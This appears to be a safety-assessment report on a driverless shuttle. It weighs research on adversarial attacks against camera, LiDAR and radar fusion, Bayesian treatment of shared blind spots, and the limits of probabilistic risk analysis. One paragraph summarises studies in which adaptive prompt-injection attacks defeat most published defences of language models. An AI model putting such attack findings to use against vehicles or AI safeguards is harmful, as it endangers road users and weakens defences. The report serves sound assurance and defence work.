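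Simulators can still be informative. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, simulated camera and LiDAR faults in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, then reproduced more than 60 percent of the resulting safety violations on a real vehicle. This is good evidence that simulated failures are often genuine, although it concerns accidental faults rather than attacks. But an assessor with thousands of simulated trials without a failure needs to know how often a real vehicle fails where the simulated one passed, and reproducing the simulator's failures doesn't measure that.

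Engineers usually assume that when one sensor is wrong, another will be right. This assumption is the basis of the redundancy analysis, and it also affects the other evidence. It encourages testers and suite designers to attack one sensor at a time, and operators to treat disagreement between sensors as the sign of an attack. Khan and colleagues noticed that researchers who defeat a single sensor often recommend fusion as the remedy without testing whether it would have stopped the attack.

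The people are the hardest cause to deal with, because teams hired under separate contracts can still have the same ideas. Attacking several sensors together takes knowledge of signal processing, machine learning and automotive engineering, and Khan and colleagues say that most research groups specialise in one or two of these. Somebody who can interfere with a LiDAR may not know how to mislead a camera at the same time. If the maker hires four teams of machine-learning specialists, all four may be strong on cameras and weak on the physics of radar.

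### One attack on several sensors

The shuttle's redundancy analysis found that if any one sensor fails, the other two suffice. People usually rely on such findings because they assume an attacker can't mislead all the sensors at once. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) set out to challenge that assumption by designing single objects to escape detection by both a camera and a LiDAR. They placed each of three types of object in 100 recorded road scenes and ran the fusion software of two open-source driving systems. More than 90 percent of the attempts succeeded.

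Some of the experiments were physical. A LiDAR on a real vehicle missed one of the objects in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature setup, both sensors missed an object at 85 to 90 percent of 20 randomly chosen positions. The most alarming result came only from a simulator, where a vehicle hit the object in all 100 runs but never hit an ordinary object of the same kind.

Cao and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the fusion software completely, perhaps after buying or renting a vehicle and reverse-engineering its software. That would be difficult for an outsider with €10,000 who is targeting a shuttle. But when Cao and colleagues tried objects designed for one fusion algorithm on another, about 75 percent of the attempts succeeded, so an attacker may not need complete knowledge of the target.

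The researchers didn't attack radar, which the shuttle also has. They argue that an emergency brake based on radar or ultrasound might not prevent the crash, and cite a study in which the emergency brakes of popular cars failed to avoid crashes 60 percent of the time. That figure doesn't show whether the shuttle's radar would have detected the object, or whether its fusion software would have relied on the radar over two sensors that showed an empty road.

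Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, attacked only the LiDAR. They found that earlier LiDAR spoofing, which feeds the sensor false signals, failed against systems that also used a camera. They then designed an attack that left the two sensors appearing to agree. The attack required no inside knowledge, and all eight algorithms they tested were vulnerable to it, including those that combined camera and LiDAR. Duke University's project page, *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, adds that three defences against LiDAR spoofing failed to detect the attack.

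Only some of these results count against C, which covers missed obstacles but not phantom ones. The attack could nearly always produce a false detection of an object 15 to 40 metres away. Hiding a real vehicle was harder. At 35 metres, the attack could hide about half of the vehicles, and one of the algorithms did better. Even so, a 50% success rate would be more than enough to refute C if an outsider could carry out the attack within the budget.

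Khan and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues of objects that interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar at once and can bypass redundancy checks. They list it among the studies with real-world tests. The shuttle uses the same three sensors, so this result bears most directly on its design.

Khan and colleagues' own demonstration is much weaker evidence. They inserted a false pedestrian into recorded camera and LiDAR data, and the software detected it with a confidence score of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene. They didn't attack any sensor, and they show one representative result. They call the software a fusion model, but it is PointPillars, which they elsewhere describe as an algorithm for LiDAR data, so it is unclear how much the false camera image contributed. The result also concerns a phantom, so it wouldn't refute C.

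### When one sensor does most of the work

A vehicle can carry several sensors and still depend mainly on one. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five algorithms that combine a camera with radar, two for detecting objects and three for estimating distances. They measured the effects of eight kinds of disturbance to the camera and three to the radar. All the disturbances were simulated on a public collection of recorded drives, and each test affected only one sensor.

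Disturbing the camera did far more damage. With the weakest setting of one kind of motion blur, the two detectors lost 14 and 20 percent of their accuracy, and with the strongest setting both lost about 25 percent. Errors in estimated distance rose by 251 percent in the worst-affected algorithm at the weakest setting, but by about 104 percent in another and by less than 50 percent in the third. At the strongest setting, the worst-affected algorithm's errors rose by 412 percent. (Zhou and colleagues give about 391 percent for both the medium and the strongest settings, but their table supports this only for the medium one.)

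By contrast, removing 70 percent of the radar's data worsened the results of all five algorithms by less than 5 percent. In the most damaging radar test, the detectors lost 4 to 8 percent of their accuracy and distance errors rose by 13 to 21 percent.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that these algorithms rely mainly on the camera and filter out or give little weight to much of the radar data. If so, the result doesn't show that the radar is secure. An attacker gains little by disturbing radar that an algorithm barely uses, but that radar also can't help much when somebody disturbs the camera. None of the five algorithms used LiDAR, so the figures don't carry over to the shuttle. The shuttle's analysts should still ask how much each sensor influences the final list of objects, because counting the sensors won't show this.

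Switching off each sensor in turn on a track, as the maker did to check the analysts' table, doesn't fully answer that question either. Fusion software can detect that a sensor has stopped sending data and rely on the others, but a sensor under attack may keep sending data that look normal, and the software may keep relying on it.

Ordinary tests can also make two detectors look more independent than they would be under attack, as a simulated experiment shows. *Agent-OBJ* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) placed simulated figures resembling pedestrians 5 to 15 metres in front of a vehicle, in 50 moments from recorded drives and from four angles. One detector used only a camera, and the other combined camera and LiDAR.

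| Type of figure | Missed by the camera detector | Missed by the fusion detector | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Designed against the camera detector | 78% | 23% | 20% |
| Designed against the fusion detector | 15% | 87% | 14% |
| Designed against both | 68% | 96% | 64% |

One detector misses 5 percent of ordinary figures, the other misses 20 percent, and both miss 1 percent, so they seem to fail independently. An assessor who saw only these results might expect both to miss a pedestrian about once in 100 times. With figures designed against both detectors, the miss rates rise to 68 and 96 percent. Independence would predict that both miss about 65 percent of these figures, which is close to the observed rate, but both detectors now fail so often that their near-independence is little help. The design of the figure is a common cause of failure, like fog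 that impairs camera and LiDAR together, except that an attacker chooses it. If half the figures in a test were ordinary and half were designed against both detectors, multiplying the two overall miss rates would predict that both fail 21 percent of the time, but they would actually both fail 32.5 percent of the time.

Li and colleagues did all of this in simulation, and their two detectors share a camera, so a pair with no sensor in common might resist attack better. The paper's comparison with older attacks is also doubtful. For the attack by Cao and colleagues, it reports that the camera detector missed the object in 18.6 percent of trials and that both detectors missed it in 20.9 percent, which is impossible if the two rates come from the same trials. The results for the new figures don't have this problem.

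### Fixed suites and adaptive attackers

The shuttle's test suite is fixed, so the maker can prepare for it, deliberately or not. An adaptive attacker tailors attacks to the shuttle. The ideal experiment would try a fixed suite and an adaptive attack on the same defended vehicle and report the success rate of each, but no published driving study seems to do this.

The closest comparison on defended systems is by Hallyburton and colleagues. If the shuttle's engineers had built their test suite from the earlier LiDAR attacks, the combination of camera and LiDAR would have passed. That result would have been accurate for those attacks, but it would not have revealed the attack designed with fusion in mind.

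Li and colleagues made a related comparison on detectors with no special defence. They gave two attack methods the same number of queries. A query means running one detector on a figure from one angle. One method changed the figure at random, while the other used the detectors' earlier responses to choose the next change. The table gives the percentage of trials in which both detectors missed the figure.

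| Queries | Random changes | Changes guided by earlier responses |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.8% | 37.0% |
| 400 | 6.7% | 45.9% |
| 800 | 13.9% | 64.0% |

The guided method had a higher success rate after 200 queries than the random one had after 800, and its rate was still rising when the experiment stopped. Random changes aren't the same as a fixed suite, but the comparison separates what an attacker gains by adapting from what it gains by making more attempts. It also suggests that the attacker's query budget matters more than the suite's size. Even tripling the number of random trials reveals little about an attacker who adapts after each query.

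An outsider can't normally query the shuttle's software hundreds of times, but she could practise on publicly available detectors and hope the result carries over. Li and colleagues tested their figures on detectors they hadn't used in the design, replacing one of the pair at a time. Both detectors missed the figures in 54 percent of trials with one replacement and 66 percent with the other. On a different dataset, recorded with different sensors, the rate was 59 percent.

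Image recognition research has long had the same problem. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Attacker Moves Second* that researchers regularly broke published defences with variants of simple, known attacks. Their own adaptive attacks on language models succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12 defences they tested, although most of the 12 had originally reported rates near zero. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the average worst-case success rate on one language model rose from 21.7 percent with fixed attacks to 41.8 percent with adaptive ones, though they measured the adaptive attacks on a smaller set of vulnerable cases.

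The camera-radar study by Zhou and colleagues also used fixed disturbances. Many resemble dirt on a lens or vibration, and none was adapted to a particular fusion algorithm. The small effect of the radar tests is therefore better evidence about faulty radars than about what a capable attacker could do to one.

### Published attacks that fail on commercial cars

Most of these experiments used research software or open-source driving systems, which may be easier to fool than a finished product. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked this for systems that read road signs. They took published attacks that hide a sign from a camera and tried them on four commercial car models from leading brands in the United States, using stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs.

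Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers. The researchers had first reproduced the attacks on research software and roughly matched or beat the original results, so poor reproduction doesn't explain the difference.

Wang and colleagues think one major reason that attacks on traffic sign recognition work less often than reported is that some cars have a kind of memory. When such a car recognises a sign, it stores the sign's content and position until it has driven past. To hide the sign, an attack therefore has to work at every moment when the car might recognise it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90 percent chance of working at each, the chance that it hides the sign throughout the approach is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. When Wang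 and colleagues allowed for this memory, the success rates of some attacks fell from a reported range of about 50 to 90 percent to 6.6 percent or less, even when the attacker knew the software completely.

This is strong evidence against treating published success rates as the risk to a real vehicle, and it should make an assessor who had read only the attack papers more confident in C. A shuttle that combines detections over time probably resists many attacks that fool a detector looking at single images. But the same memory makes it easier to create a false sign, because the attacker has to deceive the car only once. If an attack has a 0.1 chance of success at each of ten moments, it succeeds at least once 65 percent of the time. Pedestrians also move, so a vehicle can't simply remember where one stood and rely on that until it has passed.

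The attacks that did succeed worked every time against certain functions. The original paper on one of them had reported a success rate below 20 percent on unfamiliar software, so a suite designer who kept only the attacks with the best published results would have left it out of the catalogue.

Wang and colleagues also used the attacks as published, without adapting them to the cars. They considered this the most realistic threat because carmakers keep their software secret. This fairly describes an outsider who downloads a known attack, but it is less accurate for one who buys the same car and practises on it. Their experiment is in effect a fixed suite of 30 tests, most of which the cars passed.

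Two of the researchers, Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen, had previously worked on Cao and colleagues' study of camera and LiDAR. They deserve credit for testing whether attacks like those in their own field work on real products. The overlap also shows how few people produce the evidence on both sides, and a maker who consulted both papers would not be getting two independent opinions.

The shortage of research on attacks against several sensors may also be partly reassuring. Khan and colleagues treat it as a gap in the literature and attribute it to the cost of equipment, the difficulty of coordinating the attacks and the secrecy of commercial fusion software. Those obstacles would also hinder an outsider with €10,000, which makes such attacks less likely within that budget. But an assessor can't tell how much less likely from the number of papers, because researchers look for attacks that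 work across many vehicles and conditions, and an attacker may need to fool only one shuttle on one bend.

### What a quiet year means

The operator's records show no confirmed attacks in a year of service, but they would look the same under three different explanations. Capable people may have examined the shuttle, found no workable attack within their means and given up, which would support C. Attacks may have taken place without anyone recognising them. Or nobody may have taken an interest yet.

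An attack may go unrecognised even if it makes a shuttle fail to detect an obstacle and hit it. The attacker can remove an object used in the attack before investigators arrive, and they may then attribute the collision to an ordinary software error. An attacker who is only rehearsing may cause nothing worse than late braking. The attacks most likely to be missing from the logs are those that leave the sensors in agreement, and a catalogue compiled one sensor at a time is likely to omit them too.

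Even with perfect records, a year without a recorded attack would be only weak evidence that attacks are rare. If recognisable attacks occurred at random, averaging three a year across the fleet, the chance of a year without any would still be 5 percent (e^−3). If the operator recognised only half of all attacks, an average of six attacks a year would give the same chance of a year in which none were recognised.

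That calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant, which makes more sense for failures from worn brakes than for attacks. Attackers could become more interested in the shuttle because the operator extends the route to a busier town, somebody has a grievance against the company, or a researcher publishes a cheap method that others can copy. Any of these could change the rate within days, even if the shuttle stayed the same. Ten years without an incident would be better evidence than one year that attackers had not been interested so far, but they would reveal little about how the shuttle would fare once attackers started trying.

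## What a shared blind spot does to the combined figure

The shuttle's simplest Bayesian network gave 99.8 percent confidence in C, but it could not represent the possibility that all four items miss the same attack. One extra node can represent this as a hidden cause. The node states whether a weakness, if the shuttle has one, lies outside everything the four items cover. The extended network is an illustration made for this report, and its numbers are invented.

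### One hidden cause

Let b be the probability that, if C is false, every workable attack lies outside what the testers, the test suite, the redundancy analysts and the monitoring cover. The items then come out clean exactly as often as they would for a secure shuttle. If at least one workable attack lies within their coverage, they have a chance of revealing it. For a vulnerable shuttle,

P(all clean | not-C) = b × P(all clean | C) + (1 − b) × P(all clean | weakness within coverage)

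The last term can't be negative, so P(all clean | not-C) is at least b × P(all clean | C). It follows that

joint likelihood ratio = P(all clean | C) / P(all clean | not-C) ≤ 1 / b

This ceiling holds for any number of items, however good they are and however they depend on one another. Even tests that never missed a weakness within their coverage would reach only 1/b.

Suppose b is 0.15. To keep the comparison with the earlier network fair, each item on its own still has a 0.20 probability of being clean if C is false. Hidden weaknesses account for 0.15 × 0.95 = 0.1425 of that, so the chance that an item misses a weakness within its coverage must be (0.20 − 0.1425) / 0.85, or about 0.068. If the items are independent for those weaknesses,

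P(all four clean | not-C) = 0.15 × 0.95^4 + 0.85 × 0.068^4 ≈ 0.122

P(all four clean | C) is still 0.95^4, or 0.815. The joint likelihood ratio is therefore about 6.7 instead of 509, and confidence in C is 87.0 percent instead of 99.8 percent, although no single item is weaker. The next table varies b and holds the 0.95, the 0.20 and the starting confidence of 50 percent fixed.

| b | Chance that an item misses a weakness within its coverage | Joint likelihood ratio | Ceiling (1/b) | Confidence in C |
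|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 509 | None | 99.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.192 | 85.7 | 100 | 98.8% |
| 0.05 | 0.161 | 19.7 | 20 | 95.2% |
| 0.15 | 0.068 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 87.0% |
| 0.2105 | 0 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 82.6% |

The last row uses the highest b compatible with the 0.20. At that value the items miss only hidden weaknesses, and they all miss them together, so four items give exactly as much confidence as one. That confidence is 82.6 percent, the same figure the assessor got by taking the maximum of the four legs.

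With b at 0.15, confidence is 82.6 percent after one clean item, 86.6 after two, 86.9 after three and 87.0 after four. A fifth would add less than 0.002 percentage points. By then, nearly all the remaining doubt is about weaknesses that none of the items could have revealed, so more items of the same kind can't reduce it.

The assessor has no statistics for b. A value of 0.15 means that of 100 vulnerable shuttles with this kind of file, she would expect 15 to have only weaknesses that nobody looked for. Published attacks on several sensors at once give her a reason not to set b at zero, but they don't measure it. Apart from her starting confidence, her other estimates matter much less. If items missed 20 percent of the weaknesses within their coverage instead of 7 percent, her final confidence would be 86.8 percent. Her starting confidence matters because the ceiling limits only how far the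 evidence can move her. If she started at 10 percent, she could not get past 43 percent. If she started at 50 percent and wanted to reach 99, she would have to justify a value of b no higher than about 1 percent.

### Witnesses and prime numbers

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found a similar limit in police identity parades. They assume that a witness picks out the suspect 52 percent of the time if he is guilty and about 13 percent if he is innocent. If every parade were fair, a few witnesses who agreed would be convincing. But if 1 percent of parades are biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous, and each witness in those parades has a 90 percent chance of picking him whether or not he is guilty, then unanimous witnesses can never raise the probability of guilt from 50 percent to 95 percent. After the third witness, each additional one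 lowers the probability, because so much agreement suggests a biased parade.

In the shuttle's network, further clean items don't lower confidence. They just stop helping.

A second example from Gunn and colleagues is closer to the shuttle because it involves an adversary. Some cryptographic systems have to check that a number is prime, and an attacker may have supplied the number. Each round of a standard test has at most a one in four chance of passing a number that isn't prime, so k rounds should leave a chance of at most 4^−k. But a stray memory error could have altered the program so that it passes everything. If p_f is the probability of such an error, the chance of accepting a bad number is

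4^−k × (1 − p_f) + p_f

This never falls below p_f, however many rounds the computer runs. Gunn and colleagues put p_f at about 2.6 in 10 trillion for a program that stays in memory for a month, which is more than 2^80 times the error rate the engineers were aiming for. The formula has the same shape as the shuttle's, with p_f in place of b.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers ran into this problem when they tried to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions and letting the versions vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why such versions fail together even if the teams work separately. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of input x, meaning the proportion of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on x. If two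 programs are picked at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Independence would give only the first term, so the formula gives the same result as independence only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40 percent of the time, and under another 60 percent. If one condition is chosen at random for both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26 percent of the time, not the 25 percent expected under independence.

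The hidden cause is Eckhardt and Lee's model with two levels of difficulty. For the shuttle, weaknesses replace inputs, evidence items replace programs, and a "failure" is a clean report on a vulnerable shuttle. With b at 0.15, the difficulty is 0.95 for hidden weaknesses and 0.068 for the rest. The average difficulty is 0.20 and the variance is 0.099. Adding the variance to the square of the average, 0.04, gives a probability of 0.139 that two items both miss the weakness. This is more than three times what it would be if the items were independent.

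Small variations in difficulty between inputs can have large effects. In one of their examples, 99 percent of inputs cause no failures, and only one program in ten fails on even the hardest inputs. A single program fails about twice in 10,000 runs. A majority vote among five programs makes failures about 100 times rarer, but if the programs failed independently, it would make them more than 100,000 times rarer. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent. In another example, more than half of all programs fail on some inputs, so no number of programs can bring the failure rate below five in a million.

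Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real difficulty and chose these distributions for illustration. Experiments have since supported their general point. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) calls dependence between versions "a robust result", replicated in work sponsored by NASA, the nuclear industry and others. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, applies similar reasoning more broadly to redundant components. If their chance of failure varies with the operating conditions, the system is less reliable than it would be if they failed independently.

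### Deliberate differences

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the versions come from the same pool of programmers. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions developed by different methods, each of which may find different inputs difficult. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, use the resulting formula for two systems, A and B, that try to detect intruders on a computer network:

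P(both miss) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if A and B tend to miss the same attacks. It is negative if A is strong where B is weak, and the pair then does better than two independent systems would.

Suppose that half of all weaknesses involve the shuttle's camera and half involve its radar. The penetration testers miss 5 percent of the camera weaknesses and 35 percent of the radar ones, and the test suite does the reverse. Each misses 20 percent overall, but both miss only 0.05 × 0.35 = 1.75 percent of weaknesses, compared with 4 percent if their misses were independent. Two clean results would then raise confidence from 50 to 98.1 percent instead of 95.8.

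Recent evidence suggests that this can happen with software. For *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026), Almeida, Gashi and colleagues had 14 language models write programs for three programming puzzles. They paired these programs with each other and with older ones written by people, and counted a pair as failing only when both programs failed the same test. Among programs for one puzzle that failed on average once in 10,000 tests, pairing two human-written programs made failures 168 times rarer, pairing two model-written ones made them about 3,300 times rarer, and pairing one of each made them about 6,300 times rarer. If the paired programs had failed independently, failures would have been 10,000 times rarer. In some groups of programs for the same puzzle, the mixed pairs did better than they would have if their failures were independent.

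The result depends heavily on the task. For another puzzle, with programs that failed once in 100,000 tests, mixed pairs failed 407 times less often than single programs. If the failures had been independent, the pairs would have failed 100,000 times less often. Almeida and colleagues also warn that a single remaining type of fault can distort the figures for very reliable programs. In addition, nobody chose the tests to defeat both programs in a pair.

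Bloomfield and Littlewood see the same possibility for arguments, but they also give a reason for doubt. An engineer who discovers a false assumption behind one argument leg may conclude that she doesn't understand the system well, and so trust the other leg less. In one of their examples, each leg gives 90 percent confidence if its assumptions are true, and there is a 90 percent chance that they are, so one leg alone gives 81 percent confidence. If two legs with true assumptions give no more confidence than one, adding a second leg raises the figure to 89.1 percent when there is a 1 percent chance that both sets of assumptions are false, and to 85.5 percent when that chance is 5 percent. If the two sets are always false together, confidence stays at 81 percent.

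*Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) applies Littlewood and Miller's model to image recognition and gives conditions for diversity to reduce common failures. One is that the failures have different causes. The shuttle's four items don't meet this condition because they share one catalogue. Complementary strengths also can't raise the 1/b ceiling, because they help only with weaknesses that at least one item could reveal.

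### An attacker who searches

The test suite's zero-failure bound limits the average failure rate, which matters less once somebody is looking for failures. If one in a thousand random attempts works, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^n, which is 9.5 percent for 100 attempts, 63 percent for 1,000 and 99.3 percent for 5,000. An attacker who could make 5,000 attempts would therefore almost certainly defeat a shuttle that only just met the bound.

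A guided search needs fewer attempts, because the attacker can rule out some possibilities without trying them. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, measure an attacker's effort in attempts, and study an industrial motor controller with encrypted messages, where the attacker has to find the encryption keys. If someone attacking the shuttle could rule out nine-tenths of the attempts without losing any that work, the success rate would rise to one in a hundred, and 500 attempts would give the same 99.3 percent. Gashi and colleagues also point out that equipment with a long working life gives a patient attacker years to search. If the attacker works on a privately bought copy, none of those attempts will appear in the operator's service records.

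The average also hides differences between attacks. If the average success rate is at most 0.001, the rate for a kind of attack that makes up a share w of the suite's trials can still be as high as 0.001 / w. That is 1 percent for an attack that makes up a tenth of the trials, and 100 percent for one that makes up a thousandth. The average sets no bound for an attack that isn't in the suite. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detection systems separately for each category of attack, partly because attackers control the mix of attacks.

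The number of attempts depends on what each one costs. An outsider with €10,000 could afford 5,000 attempts at €2 each, which might be realistic on a computer model of the shuttle. Physical trials would more plausibly cost €100 each, allowing 100 attempts and a 9.5 percent chance of success at the original rate. But 50 such outsiders would make 5,000 attempts between them, and one who succeeded could tell the others.

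### The dispute about probabilities

The case for using probabilities in security is based on these limits on skill and money. Probabilities apply to software failures because nobody knows when an input that causes a failure will arrive, even though the program will fail on that input every time. Littlewood and Strigini recall that people once rejected probabilities for such failures because they were "systematic". Similarly, an attacker acts on purpose, but the system's owner doesn't know who will attack, with what skill, or when. Probability describes the owner's uncertainty, and anybody who calls a system "sufficiently secure" has already made a less open judgment about that uncertainty.

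They accept that some attackers are more predictable than others. Vandalism by large crowds produces plenty of data, and forecasts of mass behaviour often succeed. They think it is close to impossible to extrapolate from statistics to a single attack by a hostile government. They also note that the pattern of attacks changes once somebody finds a way in, because intruders may use it heavily until the owner closes it.

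Terrorism specialists disagreed more sharply over probabilistic risk analysis, which engineers developed for accidents in systems such as nuclear reactors. The method multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the harm it would do. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, defended its use but acknowledged that terrorists may adapt to defences and that game theory might help. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that the method can make decisions worse.

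One of their objections is that attackers may respond to the analysis itself. If defenders publish a ranking of likely attacks and protect themselves accordingly, an attacker may avoid the attacks at the top of the list, which would make the ranking wrong. An attacker can also wait for good conditions. A low success rate against the shuttle, averaged over a year's weather, is a poor guide to the success rate of an attacker who acts only in heavy fog.

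Their main objection is that attackers can do research before they choose. In their example, attack A has a 30 percent chance of success and attack B has a 60 percent chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. Defenders can reduce this to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for both. An analyst who expects the attacker to choose B would concentrate the defences on B, which saves 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 if the defences are divided. That is right if the attacker learns nothing more. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't, concentrating on B still saves 540,000 while dividing the defences saves 576,000.

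Past records can mislead for a similar reason. In another invented example, attack A has succeeded 46 percent of the time and attack B only 11 percent. Yet B works better for both skilled attackers (91 percent against 50 percent for A) and unskilled ones (10 percent against 5 percent). A looks more dangerous only because skilled attackers have mostly chosen it. If defenders make A harder, the skilled attackers may switch to B and succeed more often.

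Brown and Cox conclude that defenders should consider the whole range of probabilities consistent with what attackers might know, and choose the action with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. Their follow-up, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), goes further, arguing that defenders can't produce valid probabilities for actions that depend on knowledge they lack. This seems too strong as a general rule, since their own calculation of the 576,000 lives uses probabilities, including the 60 percent chance that the attacker's research will favour B. The calculation does show that the analyst has to model what the attacker may learn. *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (2011) similarly describes how analysts can treat an attacker's decision either as one of the defender's uncertainties or as a decision that the attacker makes.

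### The claims that survive

Confidence in C avoids part of this dispute, because C is about what an outsider could do, not what anyone will do. Gashi and colleagues likewise estimate the chance that an attacker who tries will gain the ability to cause harm, and leave the attacker's intentions aside. The shuttle's weaknesses don't change when somebody reads the assessor's report, so Brown and Cox's objections don't rule out stating her belief as a figure such as 87.0 percent. They do apply to any forecast of how often attacks will happen, and to how much weight a quiet year in service deserves as evidence. They also give the maker a reason to be careful about publishing its catalogue, since attackers could learn from it what nobody had tested.

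| What the maker might claim | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| Attacks chosen the way the suite chooses them succeed less than once in 1,000 attempts | Yes, with 99 percent confidence, if the trials were independent and the scoring was correct |
| Four clean items justify more confidence than one | Yes, but with b at 0.15 the gain is only from 82.6 to 87.0 percent |
| The four items justify 99.8 percent confidence in C | No, unless the assessor can practically rule out a shared blind spot |
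| A determined attacker has at most a one in a thousand chance of success | No, because he can make many attempts and choose among attacks |
| An attack in the coming year is unlikely | Only if there is good evidence about attackers' numbers and motives, and these change slowly |

Some comparisons also hold even when the assessor can't defend exact numbers. Littlewood and Strigini see this as a main strength of probabilistic models, which can show that one option is better than another over a wide range of assumptions. For the shuttle, reducing b from 0.15 to 0.05 would roughly triple the likelihood ratio of the present file. No number of further clean results with the same blind spot could do that, whatever confidence the assessor started with.

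## Ways to combine evidence that allow for shared blind spots

The assessor's 87.0 percent confidence in C depends on b, the probability that a vulnerable shuttle has only weaknesses that none of the four items could reveal. She guessed 0.15 for b without any data. She can show how much the guess matters, try to measure b, or ask for evidence that would reduce it. To address any remaining doubt, the maker can claim less and the authority can limit the harm an attack could cause.

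### A range instead of one figure

The easiest remedy is to repeat the calculation under different assumptions and report all the results. Confidence in C is 99.8 percent if the four items have no shared blind spot and 82.6 percent if their blind spots overlap completely. Repeating the calculation follows Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to check whether the choice of formula matters. It matters here, because doubt is almost 90 times larger with complete overlap than with none.

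The range is more useful if the assessor also reports the value of b at which the decision would change. If the authority wants 95 percent confidence, the current file is good enough only if b is no more than about 0.05. People with no opinion about "dependence" can still debate whether fewer than one in twenty vulnerable shuttles would have only weaknesses that nobody looked for.

All this takes about an hour. The main danger is that readers will mistake 82.6 percent for the worst case. It is the lowest figure only if each item on its own deserves its likelihood ratio of 4.75. If half of all vulnerable shuttles had only hidden weaknesses, the 1/b ceiling would limit the joint ratio to 2 and confidence to 66.7 percent. A maker could also quote only the top of the range.

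### Planted weaknesses and overlapping finds

To measure what the items of evidence miss, an engineer who did not help produce them can alter copies of the shuttle's software so that each copy misses obstacles in some situation. The maker then runs the usual examinations on the copies without telling the examiners what is wrong with them.

Suppose an evaluator plants 20 weaknesses in the system. The penetration testers find 14 and the test suite finds 12, including 10 that the testers also found, so both miss 4. The testers miss 30 percent and the suite misses 40 percent. If their misses were independent, both would miss 12 percent of the weaknesses, but they actually both miss 20 percent. Ignoring false alarms, two clean reports therefore have a joint likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.20 = 5, which raises confidence that the system resists attack from 50 to 83.3 percent. Multiplying the separate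 miss rates would have raised it to 89.3 percent.

Twenty is a small sample, though. Even if the items together found all 20, the zero-failure formula from the test suite would give 95 percent confidence only that they miss fewer than about 13 percent of such weaknesses. Lowering that figure to 5 percent would require planting 58 weaknesses and finding them all. With one weakness per copy and four weeks on each copy, a penetration team would need about four and a half years. The engineer could plant several weaknesses in one copy, but finding one might reveal the others. The maker also has to be certain that no altered copy reaches a real shuttle.

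Capture-recapture needs no planting. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake: they mark a first catch, release it and see how many marked fish turn up in a second. For the shuttle, two teams search the same unrepaired vehicle separately. If they find n1 and n2 weaknesses, with m in common, the estimated total is

N = n1 × n2 / m

If the first team finds 12 and the second finds 10, including 6 of the first team's 12, the second team seems to find about half of what is there. The estimated total is therefore 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the teams have found 16, so an estimated 4 remain unfound, which is evidence against C. The method can't be used on a retest that finds nothing, because there are no finds to compare.

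It also tends to underestimate the total because some weaknesses are harder than others for every team to find. Eckhardt and Lee gave the same kind of reason for why programs fail together. Suppose there are 20 weaknesses, 10 easy ones that each team has a 90 percent chance of finding and 10 hard ones that each has a 20 percent chance of finding. On average, each team finds 11 and they share 8.5, so the estimate is about 14. The teams have found 13.5 between them and would conclude that almost none are left, but 6.5 remain.

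Neither method can measure weaknesses of a kind that nobody looks for. If the system had ten more weaknesses of a kind that neither team tried, the counts would still be 12, 10 and 6, and the estimate would still be 20. The engineer can plant only the weaknesses she thinks of, and if she got her ideas from the consultant's catalogue, the catalogue will cover them all. A good result is therefore only a weak reason to lower b, although a poor one is a good reason to raise it.

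### A fifth item with different assumptions

A fifth item of the same kind would add almost nothing. Suppose instead that a new team has a 50 percent chance of finding a weakness that the first four items could not reveal. If the team finds none, the odds on C double from 6.7 to 13.3, and confidence rises to 93.0 percent. A team with a 25 percent chance would still raise it to 89.9 percent.

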